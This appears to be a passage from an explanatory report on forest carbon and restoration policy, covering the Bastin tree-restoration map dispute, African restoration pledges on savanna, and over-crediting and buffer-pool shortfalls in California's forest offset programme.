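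A rule can use a broad definition of forest and still apply only to natural forest. The Accountability Framework (2022), which sets guidelines for companies' supply chains, counts plantations as forest, but its no-deforestation rules apply to the conversion of natural forest.

### Can the global biodiversity indicators detect damaged forest?

Even a perfect map of natural forest would miss much of the damage inside it. Chazdon and colleagues cite an estimate that Tanzania's forests could lose 88 percent of their trees and up to 87 percent of their carbon and still count as forest.

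In 2022, governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which aims to maintain or restore the "integrity, connectivity and resilience" of ecosystems. A forest has high integrity if it is native and largely free of heavy human pressure. Governments must report two headline indicators for this aim, the extent of natural ecosystems and a Red List that rates each ecosystem's risk of collapse.

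The extent indicator could detect a plantation replacing natural forest if governments map the two separately. It would not detect logging that leaves a thinned forest standing. The Red List could in principle detect such logging, but in *The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework needs headline indicators*, Pillay, Watson and colleagues consider its risk categories too coarse to show gradual change. Many African and Asian countries have not yet assessed their forests for the Red List, so they will probably report only forest cover.

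Ferrier, Ware and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem extent is a necessary but not sufficient indicator*, estimated how much this omission could matter. They began with a standard ecological rule for predicting how many species survive when habitat shrinks:

share of species persisting = (share of original forest remaining)^0.25

A country with half its forest left would keep 0.5^0.25, or 84 percent, of its forest plant species. Across countries, the rule predicts that an average of 91.1 percent will persist. When Ferrier and colleagues also accounted for the forest's condition, its connection to other forest, and differences in plant species from place to place, the average fell to 59.3 percent.

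These are long-term predictions for plants, not observed extinctions. The map of forest condition relies largely on signs of human pressure, such as those visible from satellites, so the size of the drop depends on how well those signs match conditions on the ground. Discounting damaged forest was likely to lower the estimate anyway, so the comparison between countries is more informative. Forest extent alone explained only 58 percent of the variation in the estimates that included forest condition, so two countries with the same share of forest left could have very different prospects for their plants.

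The framework recognizes the forest-condition index that Ferrier and colleagues used and an index of habitat for biodiversity. Governments can use both to track the loss of integrity, but they don't have to report them.

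## Why were grasslands mapped as places to plant trees?

Maps of "restoration potential" estimate how many more trees each place could hold, but they can show trees as missing from land that was never forest. According to REDD-Monitor's *The trouble with trees* (2020), a World Resources Institute (WRI) atlas classed 900 million hectares of savanna and other grassy land as deforested or degraded. That area included the Serengeti and Kruger wildlife reserves in Africa. Irwin, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, credits such research with making tree-planting programmes more ambitious.

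### How to map missing trees

The best-known map comes from Bastin, Finegold and colleagues (2019), in *The global tree restoration potential*. They made it in four steps:

1. They estimated tree cover from images of 78,774 plots in protected areas, where people have had relatively little effect on the vegetation.
2. They trained a machine-learning model to predict this cover from ten sets of data on soil and climate.
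3. They ran the model for all the world's land, to estimate how much tree cover each place would have without people.
4. They subtracted the trees already there and left out farmland and cities.

Bastin and colleagues used the model to estimate that the world could support 4.4 billion hectares of canopy, compared with 2.8 billion today. Leaving out farmland and cities reduced the difference to 0.9 billion hectares. They multiplied this area by the average carbon stored in each type of ecosystem and concluded that the new trees could hold 205 billion tonnes of carbon once mature.

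These are hectares of canopy, so a hectare half covered by trees counts as 0.5. The land involved covers about twice that area, 1.7 to 1.8 billion hectares, and includes grassland as well as degraded and bare soil.

The model predicts tree cover fairly well, explaining about 71 percent of the variation in plots held back from training. The problem is the last step, which treats any shortfall from the predicted cover as room for restoration.

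In a savanna, the shortfall may be entirely natural. Grass dries out and burns, and the fires kill young trees before they grow tall enough to survive. Elephants, antelope and other large animals eat many of the rest. None of the ten datasets covered fire or grazing.

Suppose two reserves have the same climate and soil. One rarely burns and has 70 percent tree cover, while the other burns every few years and has 10 percent. A model based only on climate and soil would predict the same tree cover for both, perhaps 40 percent. The second reserve then seems to lack trees on 30 percent of its area, although nobody has cleared any there. Every 1,000 hectares of similar savanna would add 300 hectares to the world's estimated "restoration potential".

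The predicted cover is a poor baseline here because the land would not have reached it by itself. Bastin and colleagues noticed part of the problem when they wrote that some protected areas have more trees than expected because fires are rare there.

Ecologists disagree about how much of Africa has a climate that could support either forest or savanna. Higgins and colleagues argued in 2023 that little of it does. If they are right, climate largely determines the vegetation, and a model based on climate is less likely to make this error. Bond and Pausas challenged their method in *We need mechanistic models to explain Alternative Ecosystem States in tropical vegetation* (2023).

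### The dispute over 205 billion tonnes

Bastin and colleagues originally called tree restoration "our most effective climate change solution to date". *Science* published several responses in October 2019. *The claim that global tree restoration is our most effective climate change* (Lang, 2019) summarizes those responses and the reply from Bastin and colleagues.

Joseph Veldman and colleagues argued that the carbon estimate was about five times too large, which would put the correct figure at roughly 40 billion tonnes. They said that Bastin and colleagues had counted twice the likely gain in soil carbon and relied heavily on planting trees in savannas and grasslands. They also objected to including regions where new trees would warm the climate by darkening the land. They added that savannas with fewer trees than the model predicts are not necessarily degraded, and that restoring a savanna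 more often requires cutting trees and setting controlled fires than planting trees.

Simon Lewis, whose team had analysed the Bonn Challenge pledges, and other colleagues objected that the assumed carbon per hectare was double the figure in earlier studies. Bastin and colleagues replied that those studies defined forest differently.

Taylor and Marconi (2020), in *Rethinking global carbon storage potential of trees*, separately recalculated the figure using global data on the relationship between tree cover and carbon. Their estimate was 71.7 to 75.7 billion tonnes, with a lot of uncertainty about soil. That is nearly twice Veldman's figure but still far below the original estimate of 205 billion tonnes.

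The original figure also doesn't show how quickly the trees would store the carbon. Thomas Crowther, the senior author, told *The Economist* that storing 205 billion tonnes would take more than 200 years, and that it would be "amazing" to reach even a tenth of it. *Can trees solve the climate crisis* (Sterman and Kapmeier, 2020) used a climate simulator to test a programme on 900 million hectares that began immediately. In the simulation, the trees removed 348 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, which contain about 95 billion tonnes of carbon, and lowered the global temperature by only about a tenth of a degree. *Comment on 'The global tree restoration potential'* (Friedlingstein, Allen and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the original estimate was inconsistent with how the carbon cycle responds to emissions.

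In their reply, Bastin and colleagues stood by their numbers. They said they had mapped where trees "can" exist and had taken no position on where anyone "should" plant them. They agreed that new trees could warm some regions, but considered this effect beyond the scope of their study.

This defence has some merit, because they had warned in the paper that restoration must not destroy native grasslands. But the total of 205 billion tonnes includes carbon from trees on grassy land, so anyone who heeds the warning has to use a smaller number. Bastin also blurred the distinction between "can" and "should" when he said of planting trees in a publicity video that "you can do that everywhere".

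In *Erratum for the Report*, Bastin, Finegold and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that it had been incorrect to call tree restoration the most effective solution to climate change. They changed the abstract to call it "one of the most effective carbon drawdown solutions". The corrected paper still gives 0.9 billion hectares and 205 billion tonnes.

### What planting does to old grassland

Many grassland plants need full sunlight and cannot live under a closed canopy. The Conversation's *The long shadow of colonial forestry is a threat to savannas* reports that dense tree cover quickly reduces the diversity of grassland species, which is slow and difficult to restore. Felling the trees a few decades later would therefore not undo the damage.

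The effect on soil carbon is less clear. In *Land availability and policy commitments limit global climate mitigation from forestation*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) modelled it from 1,595 paired field observations worldwide. They estimated that planting trees in subtropical African savannas would add 0.18 tonnes of soil carbon per hectare a year, give or take 0.37. Over 30 years, that is a gain of about 5 tonnes per hectare, with a range from a loss of 6 tonnes to a gain of 17.

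The trees usually store much more. Wang and colleagues estimate that, across the tropics, trees and soil together gain an average of 5.28 tonnes per hectare a year. Counting only carbon would therefore tend to favour planting on savanna, but they still consider savanna unsuitable because planting there harms biodiversity.

Carbon figures also leave out reflectivity, or albedo. Trees are usually darker than grass or snow, so they absorb more sunlight and warm their surroundings. Wang and colleagues excluded places where this warming would be a serious problem, but still estimate that it would cancel out 1.3 billion of the 12.5 billion tonnes of carbon that current pledges could store on suitable land.

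Trees can also use more water than the grass they replace, leaving less for streams. In Mongabay's *To benefit biodiversity, climate, restoring lost forests works best* (2025), the ecologist Kate Parr of the University of Liverpool says that adding trees to savannas can reduce the supply of drinking water, raise the risk of fire and interfere with cattle grazing. Plantation fires can be far worse than ordinary grass fires. The ecologist Nicola Stevens describes some so large that even wealthy countries have to let them burn, in Mongabay's *Do tree planting projects on grasslands increase fire risk* (2023). These fires leave bare soil that absorbs rain poorly, and the runoff carries sediment into rivers.

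### Are Africa's restoration pledges aimed at grassland?

AFR100, an African initiative linked to the Bonn Challenge, set out in 2015 to bring 100 million hectares into restoration by 2030. In *Conflation of reforestation with restoration is widespread*, Parr, te Beest and Stevens (2024) examined how much of the pledged area was savanna or grassland. They compared each country's pledge with a map of its natural ecosystems and used a database of reforestation projects to see where planting was under way.

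Governments had pledged 133.6 million hectares. The Gambian newspaper The Point reported that Parr and colleagues classed 70.1 million of those hectares, an area larger than France, as non-forest ecosystems. In 18 countries, the pledge was larger than the total forest area, so it had to include land outside forests.

In the project data, about 52 percent of projects were in savanna or grassland, and around half of those were agroforestry. Almost 60 percent of the agroforestry projects used non-native trees, according to Down To Earth's *Threat to African tropical grasslands by misguided tree planting, study warns* (2024).

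An AFR100 spokesperson objected that Parr and colleagues had wrongly equated restoration with reforestation. The spokesperson said in a response reproduced by Rainforest Rescue that agroforestry adds trees to existing cropland and does not turn farms into forests. Sean Dewitt of WRI said that the "vast majority" of AFR100 projects were agroforestry, according to The Verge Today's *Tree planting campaign afr100 forests science critique*.

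In *FLR*, Wennerholm, Ingemarsson and Tengberg focused on eight countries that Parr and colleagues had described as having no forest cover. These countries accounted for 25.9 million of the pledged hectares. One of them, Burkina Faso, has farmland where people protect scattered trees for food, fodder and medicine, and these trees can also help rain soak into the ground. Wennerholm and colleagues added that overgrazing and farming have badly eroded some savannas, and that these need some kind of restoration.

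This dispute is partly about what counts as "forest". Parr and colleagues classified land by its natural ecosystem, so a field with a few trees in a savanna region counts as non-forest. Wennerholm and colleagues cited data from the FAO, whose 10 percent canopy threshold for forest includes some open savanna.

The objections weaken the figure for pledges more than the figure for projects. A government that pledges to restore a hectare of savanna may intend to plant few trees on it or none, so the 70.1 million hectares may not all become forest. But even if every agroforestry project is harmless, about a quarter of all the projects were planting trees in savanna or grassland for other purposes. That quarter is a share of projects, not of hectares, and some of the land may already have been degraded.

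AFR100's principles rule out turning native grassland into forest, but The Conversation described a review of African restoration projects that found none restoring grassland. Parr accepts that agroforestry benefits people, but says that adding trees to a non-forest ecosystem does not restore it.

### How much land is left?

Some of the critics have since helped to make better maps. Veldman co-wrote *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation* (Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues, 2025), which defines reforestation as restoring forest only where it naturally occurs. Josep Canadell, who co-signed the 2019 comment by Friedlingstein and colleagues, worked on the new estimate by Wang and colleagues.

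Wang and colleagues excluded land where new forest would threaten biodiversity, warm the surface or worsen water shortages. They then checked how much of the remaining land was covered by governments' planting pledges. For comparison, they applied their own growth rates to the land on the Bastin map and on a 2017 map by Griscom and colleagues, which already left out natural grasslands and some northern regions.

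| Land available for new forest | Million hectares | Carbon stored by 2050 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bastin and colleagues | 891 | 91.1 |
| Griscom and colleagues | 678 | 63.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, after exclusions | 389 | 39.9 |
| All land pledged by governments | 230 | 21.4 |
| Pledged land that passes the exclusions | 120 | 12.5 |

Every row works out at roughly 90 to 105 tonnes of carbon per hectare, so the differences in total carbon come almost entirely from the amount of land.

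The main article does not give a global breakdown of why land was excluded. In Africa, only 16 million hectares passed the checks, mainly because Wang and colleagues protected biodiversity by ruling out savannas and other ecosystems that trees would harm.

The drop from 389 to 120 million hectares has a different cause. The other 269 million hectares are ecologically suitable, but no government has pledged to plant them. Mongabay attributed the fall from 40 to 12.5 billion tonnes to environmental and social constraints, but Wang and colleagues had already applied the ecological limits to reach the 40 billion figure. The 12.5 billion figure could therefore rise if governments pledged more suitable land.

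Many pledges are in the wrong places. African governments have pledged 115.5 million hectares, which is half of the total and about seven times the suitable land on the continent. AFR100's objection could apply here too, since some of that land may be meant for restoration without new forest. European countries have pledged only 13 percent of their suitable area and South American countries 16 percent. Brazil has 78 million suitable hectares, mostly in recently deforested parts of the Amazon.

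## Do California's forest credits reflect extra carbon?

Bastin and colleagues treated any shortfall from their predicted tree cover as room for more trees. California's carbon market also compares forests with a benchmark, in this case a regional average for carbon. It pays forest owners for carbon above that average, on the assumption that they would otherwise have logged their forests down to it.

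California limits greenhouse gas emissions from refineries, power plants and other large sources. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues a limited number of allowances, each of which permits one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions or the equivalent. Companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit, but they can use offset credits instead for up to 6 percent of their emissions (the limit since 2026). Each credit should represent one tonne that a project outside the capped industries has removed from the air or kept out of it. If a forest would have stored that tonne anyway, the credit lets a refinery emit an extra tonne without any extra carbon storage to make up for it.

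By late 2025 the programme had issued more than 281 million credits to projects in 38 states, according to CARB. More than four-fifths of the credits issued by 2020 came from forests.

### How a forest earns credits

Most of the forest credits go to "improved forest management", which means running an existing forest so that it holds more carbon, for instance by waiting longer between harvests. The first batch of credits depends on four steps:

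1. The owner measures how much carbon the forest holds now.
2. The owner models how much it would hold, on average, over the next 100 years without the scheme. This is the baseline. The logging plan behind it must be legal and financially feasible, but the owner need not have intended to carry it out.
3. The owner checks the baseline against "common practice", the average carbon in forests that CARB classes as similar in the same region. If the forest starts above common practice, its baseline cannot fall below it.
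4. CARB issues credits for the difference between the carbon measured now and the baseline, after some deductions.

The owner can earn more credits later as the trees grow. But Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* that the upfront credits made up about 63 percent of all the offset credits CARB had issued by September 2020.

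The common-practice rule is a sensible response to earlier offset schemes, which let each project argue for its own baseline. Many projects made dubious claims. Under California's rule, an owner with a carbon-rich forest cannot claim that loggers would otherwise have cleared it.

However, owners can see from the rule how low they can set their baselines, and each tonne they take off earns them another credit. Badgley and colleagues found that 89 percent of the projects they analysed had baselines within 5 percent of common practice. One project's documents describe using an optimization method to get as close to common practice as possible. Some of these owners might have logged that heavily, but it is implausible that nearly all of them would have. This regional average therefore largely determines how many credits a project receives.

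### Why the average attracts carbon-rich forests

*Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets*, an explainer by Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021) for the nonprofit CarbonPlan, gives average carbon stocks for three forest types that CARB combined in the Southern Cascades region. If the three types had equal weight, which is a simplification, the regional average would be 125.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre (about 0.4 hectares).

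| Forest type | Average stock | Difference from 125.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanoak | 192.4 | +67.3 |
| Douglas fir | 122.5 | −2.6 |
| Ponderosa pine | 60.4 | −64.7 |

Suppose three people each own 1,000 acres of a different forest type, and none of them plans to log. The tanoak owner can claim 67,300 credits, before deductions, by modelling a baseline at the regional average. These credits are worth about $920,000 at $13.67 each, the market price that Badgley and colleagues used. The other two owners have no surplus to sell, so they have little reason to join. The payment leads to no extra carbon storage, because the tanoak owner would not have logged without it.

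The average in this example is correct, because the surplus and the shortfalls cancel out across the three forests. But the scheme pays for surpluses without charging for shortfalls, and joining is voluntary, so it mainly attracts owners whose forests were already above average. Economists call this adverse selection, which occurs when people who know more than the regulator about their own situation join because the rules happen to favour them. An owner could follow every rule, believe the forest deserved protection and still receive credits for carbon that was never at risk.

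The actual common-practice figure for mixed conifer forest in the Southern Cascades was 121.8 tonnes per acre, close to the simplified one. This figure combined three subregions with different climates. Mixed conifer forests in the wet western subregion averaged 150.5 tonnes, compared with 120.6 and 100.6 in the drier two. An average western forest therefore started 28.7 tonnes per acre above the common-practice figure, and most of the region's projects are in the west.

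A New Mexico project consisting mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine enrolled as pinyon and juniper woodland, a category for which CARB had set common practice at zero. Any forest in that category with some trees on it therefore counted as above average. The project earned 4.4 million upfront credits, although it held less carbon than comparable forests of the same species. CARB later raised the common practice figure for the category, but only to 8.74 tonnes per acre.

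### How many credits were excess?

To estimate the error across the programme, Badgley and colleagues transcribed the records of 65 projects, which had earned 102.1 million upfront credits. They used an algorithm to match each project to US Forest Service plots in the same region with a similar mix of tree species. They then replaced common practice with the average for those plots and recalculated the credits under CARB's rules.

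They estimated that CARB had issued 30.0 million too many credits, or 29.4 percent of those they analysed. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 20.5 to 38.6 million credits, or 20.1 to 37.8 percent. The excess credits were worth about $410 million at the market price and outnumbered the 24.6 million credits then in the buffer pool, the programme's reserve against fire and other losses.

The results for single projects are much less certain. A Northern California project with mostly tanoak and Douglas fir received about half its credits in error, with an interval of 31.5 to 68.6 percent. For an Alaskan project with almost all Sitka spruce, the estimate was 13.4 percent, but the interval includes zero. Inventory plots are sparse in Alaska, where CARB issued more than 9.5 million upfront credits in one area based on 79 plots.

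A few projects received too few credits, according to this recalculation. Three of them are on the northern coast, where tanoak forests hold less carbon than the redwood and Douglas fir around them. Comparing these projects with other tanoak forests therefore lowers the baseline and increases the credits. But tanoak often dominates there because loggers took the more valuable conifers, which may eventually grow back. The recalculation considers only today's trees, so it may overstate how many credits these projects missed.

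The 29.4 percent estimate covers only one kind of error, so the other 70.6 percent of the credits may not represent extra carbon either. Badgley and colleagues corrected the regional average but kept the assumption that owners would log down to it. If an owner never meant to log, all of the upfront credits are excess, even if the average is correct. To find out whether the scheme changed anything, researchers have to look at what owners did.

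### Did owners log less?

In *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* (2022), Coffield, Vo and colleagues examined all 37 improved forest management projects in California. Using satellite-based maps of carbon (1986–2017) and logging (1986–2021), they compared the projects with private forest within two kilometres, private forest across the wider region, and land with a similar climate and productivity.

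Forests near the coast had been gaining carbon at about 1 percent a year since the 1980s, whether or not they later joined the scheme. Many were probably recovering from heavy logging in the 1950s to 1970s. The scheme's flat baseline does not include this growth, so owners can earn credits for a recovery that was already under way.

The choice of land also suggests that some of it was at little risk of being logged. Tanoak is worth much less as timber than redwood. It made up 35.2 percent of the carbon in the project of one timber company, Green Diamond, but 17.9 percent on the company's other land in the state. Redwood made up 4.3 percent of the carbon in the project and 25.2 percent on the other land.

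Coffield and colleagues tested for a change after enrolment in the 16 projects that had started by 2014. In their main dataset, the rate of carbon gain did not rise by a statistically significant amount in any project, and it fell significantly in 10. A second dataset showed one significant rise. The rate also fell in nearby forests, so the scheme probably did not cause the decline. Logging did not drop significantly after enrolment.

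These tests cover only 16 projects and three to five years of carbon data after enrolment. The satellite maps tend to underestimate carbon in very dense forest, and the projects' own reports showed carbon increasing 2.4 times as fast as the maps did. Underestimation by the maps matters less when comparing projects with similar forests, because it should affect both.

Stapp and colleagues (2023), in *Little evidence of management change in California's forest offset program*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger sample of 90 projects in 24 states. They used satellite images to detect logging and other management that disturbed the forest between 1985 and 2020. Owners disturbed an average of 0.16 percent of project land each year, about 28 percent less than the 0.22 percent disturbed across the surrounding regions. Most of that difference arose before the projects began.

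The abstract describes the projects' carbon stocks as "127% higher" than regional averages, which would mean more than double. The figures in the article show that they were 127 percent *of* the average, or 27 percent higher. That is still enough to earn a large number of credits.

Stapp and colleagues then paired points inside the projects with points outside that had similar terrain, land cover and distance to roads and sawmills. They compared the change in logging on project land with the change on the matched land, over three years and then five years on either side of enrolment. If logging fell by the same amount on both, the fall would not count as an effect of the programme. They found no significant effect overall, but on land owned by timber investment funds, logging after enrolment was lower than expected from the matched land. These funds had received nearly a quarter of the credits,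 so part of the programme may well have changed how owners managed their forests.

The two satellite studies and the recalculation of credits use different methods, which makes their broad agreement more convincing. But they are not wholly independent, because Badgley and two of his co-authors also worked on the study by Coffield and colleagues.

### The case for the programme

CARB describes offset credits as coming from "rigorously verified emissions reductions". Outside verifiers check the carbon measurements, and CARB checks that projects have followed the rules. But these checks would not catch the errors that Badgley and colleagues found, because the errors are in the rules themselves. For example, a verifier can confirm that a tanoak forest holds 192.4 tonnes per acre without asking whether 125 is a fair comparison.

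Supporters also have evidence from a 2017 review of the programme, which found that logging was under way at most projects when they joined, according to REDD-Monitor's *California's forest offsets do not address climate change* (2017). The researchers took this as a sign that the programme as a whole yields extra carbon, reasoning that owners who are already logging are more likely to change what they do.

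Past logging is ambiguous evidence, however, because critics can count both high and low rates against the scheme. Coffield and colleagues found that four inland projects belonging to the timber company Sierra Pacific Industries had more than twice as much past logging as the wider region. They interpreted this as a sign that the company was earning credits while its trees grew back from earlier harvests. Stapp and colleagues found unusually little past logging on most projects, and concluded that those forests had not been under threat. Owners' behaviour after joining is a better test, and the evidence so far supports the critics.

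The strongest reason for caution is that the data cover only a few years. The baseline behind the upfront credits is a 100-year average, and an owner who joined in 2014 has promised to keep the carbon stored into the next century. The data cannot show whether trees that loggers would otherwise have cut will still be standing in 2060. Some management that increases carbon storage later, such as thinning a crowded stand, even looks like extra logging at first. Stapp and colleagues therefore stress that their assessment is early.

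Logging is also rare enough that a real change could be hard to detect. It affects about 0.16 percent of the land a year, so owners who stopped all logging would spare less than 1 percent of their land in five years.

But low rates of logging also make steep baselines harder to believe. Badgley and colleagues show one project whose baseline falls from about 170 to 100 tonnes per acre within 25 years. Timber investment funds disturbed 0.43 percent of their land a year across the regions that Stapp and colleagues studied. At that rate, loggers would reach about 11 percent of the land in 25 years, so it is unlikely that most owners would have logged as heavily as that baseline assumes. Any single baseline could still be right, because the satellite method can miss light thinning and a particular owner may cut far more than average.

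The low price of credits is another reason for doubt. Stapp and colleagues report that in most economic models, owners need more than $50 per tonne to make delaying a harvest worthwhile, but California's credits had sold for less than $20. An owner who could make good money from logging would usually do better to log, so the payment is more attractive to owners who had no such plans.

Waiting for a century of evidence would not protect buyers or the climate, because the scheme issues many credits at the start. Coffield and colleagues report that the first batch of credits in California's projects was on average 26.5 times the number issued in each later year.

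### Credits for avoided deforestation

In the tropics, many projects sell credits for preventing deforestation rather than for changing how owners log. Their baseline is a forecast of how much forest people would have cleared without the project. Suppose a developer forecasts the loss of 1,000 hectares, and only 200 are lost. The developer claims to have saved 800. If similar forest without a project lost the equivalent of 300 hectares, the project saved only 100, so seven-eighths of its credits are excess.

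According to Badgley and colleagues, West and colleagues found in 2020 that Brazilian forest projects were systematically over-credited because standard baselines did not represent local conditions. Even a project in intact forest that reports no clearing can therefore be selling credits for very little extra carbon. The California programme at least derives its baselines from measured forests, but both approaches give the wrong result when the comparison forest differs from the project forest.

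### What changes when credits count under the cap?

AB 1207, a law California passed in September 2025, requires CARB to remove one allowance from the market for each offset credit that companies use. The implementing regulation took effect on 1 September 2026 (CARB, *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation*, 2026). Previously, using credits did not affect the number of allowances, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO, 2025).

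Suppose the cap is 100 tonnes and companies use 6 credits. Under the old arrangement they could emit 106 tonnes. Under the new one, CARB retires 6 allowances, so the remaining 94 allowances and the 6 credits together permit 100 tonnes.

| Arrangement | Companies emit | Extra carbon stored | Net emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, all credits real | 106 | 6 | 100 |
| Old, all credits worthless | 106 | 0 | 106 |
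| New, all credits real | 100 | 6 | 94 |
| New, all credits worthless | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A worthless credit no longer pushes net emissions above the cap, but it still leaves the atmosphere one tonne worse off than a real credit, which now takes emissions below the cap.

CARB says it had already been moving allowances from the yearly budgets into a reserve meant to limit price spikes, on the assumption that companies would use as many credits as the rules allowed. Companies could have bought those allowances if prices had risen far enough, but CARB has never needed to hold a sale from the reserve, so past credits may have raised emissions by less than the simple example suggests. The new law makes the reduction permanent by retiring the allowances.

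The economist Meng (2026) pointed out in *Alternative Implementation for Offsets Under the Cap* that the law did not specify whether CARB should remove allowances before or after companies use the credits. In January 2026 CARB's staff proposed setting aside enough allowances each year to cover the maximum use of credits, then retiring the number that matched actual use. According to ICAP's *California Air Resources Board adopts regulatory updates to the Cap-and-Invest Program* (2026), under the adopted rule CARB retires allowances from the following year's budget.

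None of this gives an individual company or forest owner a reason to care more about the quality of credits. A credit still covers a full tonne of a company's emissions, however little extra carbon it represents, and usually costs less than an allowance. Owners of carbon-rich forests can still profit from a low regional average. The cost of a bad credit now falls more on other companies, which have to compete for fewer allowances, and on their customers.

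A companion law, SB 840, requires CARB to update the crediting rules by 1 January 2029 to reflect the best available science, and to review them every five years after that. According to the LAO, CARB previously had no legal duty to update them. CARB must also complete a study of offsets by the end of 2026.

Using averages from more closely matched forests would remove some of the error. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* describes its researchers' work on better baselines. But some types of forest have too few inventory plots for a reliable comparison. Badgley and colleagues suggest that CARB might have to exclude those forests, which would narrow the broad eligibility the original rules were written to provide.

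## What happens when credited forests burn?

A credit that represents extra stored carbon when CARB issues it can still fail later. Carbon dioxide from a refinery affects the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so a forest can balance it only by keeping the same amount out of the air for about as long. If the trees burn after 20 years, the atmosphere has both the refinery's emissions and the forest's. A release of carbon already credited as stored is called a reversal.

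California law requires offset credits to be permanent, which CARB interprets as lasting at least 100 years. Badgley and colleagues know of no programme with a longer requirement (*California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, 2022). Standards for voluntary credits usually require 20 to 40 years.

### How the buffer pool works

CARB insures its credits with a buffer pool of unsold credits. Each project contributes a share of its credits based on fixed ratings for different risks. When a project loses carbon to fire or disease, CARB cancels one credit from the pool for each tonne lost, up to the number the project earned, and buyers' credits stay valid.

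| Risk | Share of credits a project deposits | Share of all deposits by January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% | 19% |
| Disease and insects | 3% | 18% |
| Other natural disasters | 3% | 18% |
| Bankruptcy, overcutting and similar | 1–9% | 44% |

Suppose a project earns 1 million credits, deposits 16 percent of them (160,000) in the pool, and can sell the other 840,000. If a fire later releases 300,000 tonnes, CARB cancels 300,000 credits from the pool, 140,000 more than the project put in. Other projects' deposits cover the difference, so the pool lasts only if total deposits keep up with total losses.

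Badgley and colleagues could not find any analysis that justified the ratings. The wildfire rating is the same in upstate New York as in the dry forests of the West, so an owner in a fire-prone place contributes no more toward insurance than one in a wet place. The rating also does not account for a warming climate.

The deposits are also small compared with the carbon at risk. A project earns credits only for carbon above its baseline, but a fire can also release the carbon below it. An acre of tanoak forest in the Southern Cascades with 192.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a baseline of 125.1 would earn about 67 credits and deposit 16 percent of them, or about 11. If a fire destroyed a fifth of the acre's carbon, CARB would have to cancel 38 credits, more than three times the deposit. Across 74 projects, Badgley and colleagues found that deposits equalled 16.8 percent of the credits but only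 4.5 percent of the carbon on the land.

### A century's fire reserve, used in a decade

By January 2022, fires had burned six projects. CARB had verified the losses from two of them, in 2015 and 2018, and cancelled 1.1 million credits from the pool. The other four burned in the severe fire seasons of 2020 and 2021.

Badgley and colleagues estimated the losses from those four. They started with the carbon each owner last reported, used Forest Service maps to estimate how many trees the fires killed, and subtracted the carbon that would stay in salvaged timber. For two projects without such a map, they used the tree death rate from an earlier fire in similar forest.

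The 2022 study estimated the unverified losses at 4.6 to 5.7 million credits. Adding the verified losses brought the total to 5.7 to 6.8 million, or 95 to 114 percent of the credits that projects had deposited in the pool to cover a century of fire losses. The range reflects two sets of assumptions and is not a statistical confidence interval. The Climate Trust, a nonprofit that develops offset projects and has defended the pool, estimated that three of the projects lost 6.8 million tonnes, more than the study's estimate of 4.3 to 5.5 million for the same three.

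CarbonPlan has continued to track credits lost to fire. By February 2024, fires had destroyed nearly 11 million credits, while just over 6 million had been set aside to cover fire losses (Badgley, 2024, *Fire threatens the integrity of California’s forest offset program*). The damage was severe enough to end three projects.

In July 2026 a fire burned more than half of the Opal Mountain project in central Oregon. In *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, Badgley (2026) expected the fire to end the project and remove over 500,000 credits from the pool, about 2 percent of those remaining. Badgley expected at least as large a loss from the Colville project in eastern Washington, which had already burned in 2021. Badgley made these forecasts while the fires were still spreading, so the losses were unverified.

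Disease could also drain the pool. The crediting rules favour tanoak forests, and tanoak is the main victim of an invasive disease called sudden oak death. Twenty projects hold 14.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in living tanoaks. Bay laurel, which spreads the disease, grows in 17 projects with tanoak. Badgley and colleagues estimate that if half the tanoak in those 17 projects died, 6.3 million credits would be lost, or 110 percent of all deposits against disease and insects. The figure is 82 percent in their milder scenario and 159 percent in their harsher one. CARB had not verified any losses from disease at the time, but all 20 projects were within 50 kilometres of a confirmed infection.

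### How big would the pool need to be?

In *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks*, Wu, Badgley and colleagues (2026) applied machine learning to forest inventory plots, satellite data and climate projections. They mapped the risk of losing forest carbon to fire, drought or insects across the contiguous United States over the next 100 years. They then calculated how many buffer credits 116 existing projects in California's programme would need to cover their expected losses.

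Climate change raises the share of forest area projected to suffer a reversal from wildfire at least once in the century from 10 to 33 percent, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change*. The increases for drought, from 19 to 21 percent, and insects, from 23 to 25 percent, are smaller. In large parts of Idaho, Southern California, Arizona and New Mexico, the chance of a reversal from fire is at least 80 percent.

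The projects would need about 82.4 million credits in the pool, according to Wu's university, Tsinghua. Wu and colleagues conclude that the pool is too small by a factor of 6.3 on average (range 2.2 to 8.0).

The range reflects different assumptions about future climate, disturbance severity and which carbon to include. The required pool is larger if fires are more severe, and smaller if the estimate counts carbon in regrowing trees or salvaged timber. Even at the low end of the range, the pool is less than half the required size.

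In UPR's *Forest carbon credits may be underestimating climate risks, study finds* (2026), William Anderegg, the study's senior author, gave two reasons for the shortfall: the required deposits are too small, and many projects are in very high-risk places. Badgley and the economist Danny Cullenward worked on both this study and the 2022 one, so the two are not independent, but the 2022 study relies mainly on fires that had already happened and the newer one on projections.

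Ratings that vary by location would address both problems, because owners in fire-prone places would have to deposit more and would have less reason to join. In *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks*, published by the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, Cullenward describes a draft tool of this kind for the carbon market under the Paris Agreement. The tool uses a global extension of the work by Wu and colleagues. Cullenward sits on the expert panel that released the tool.

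### When stored carbon is also fuel

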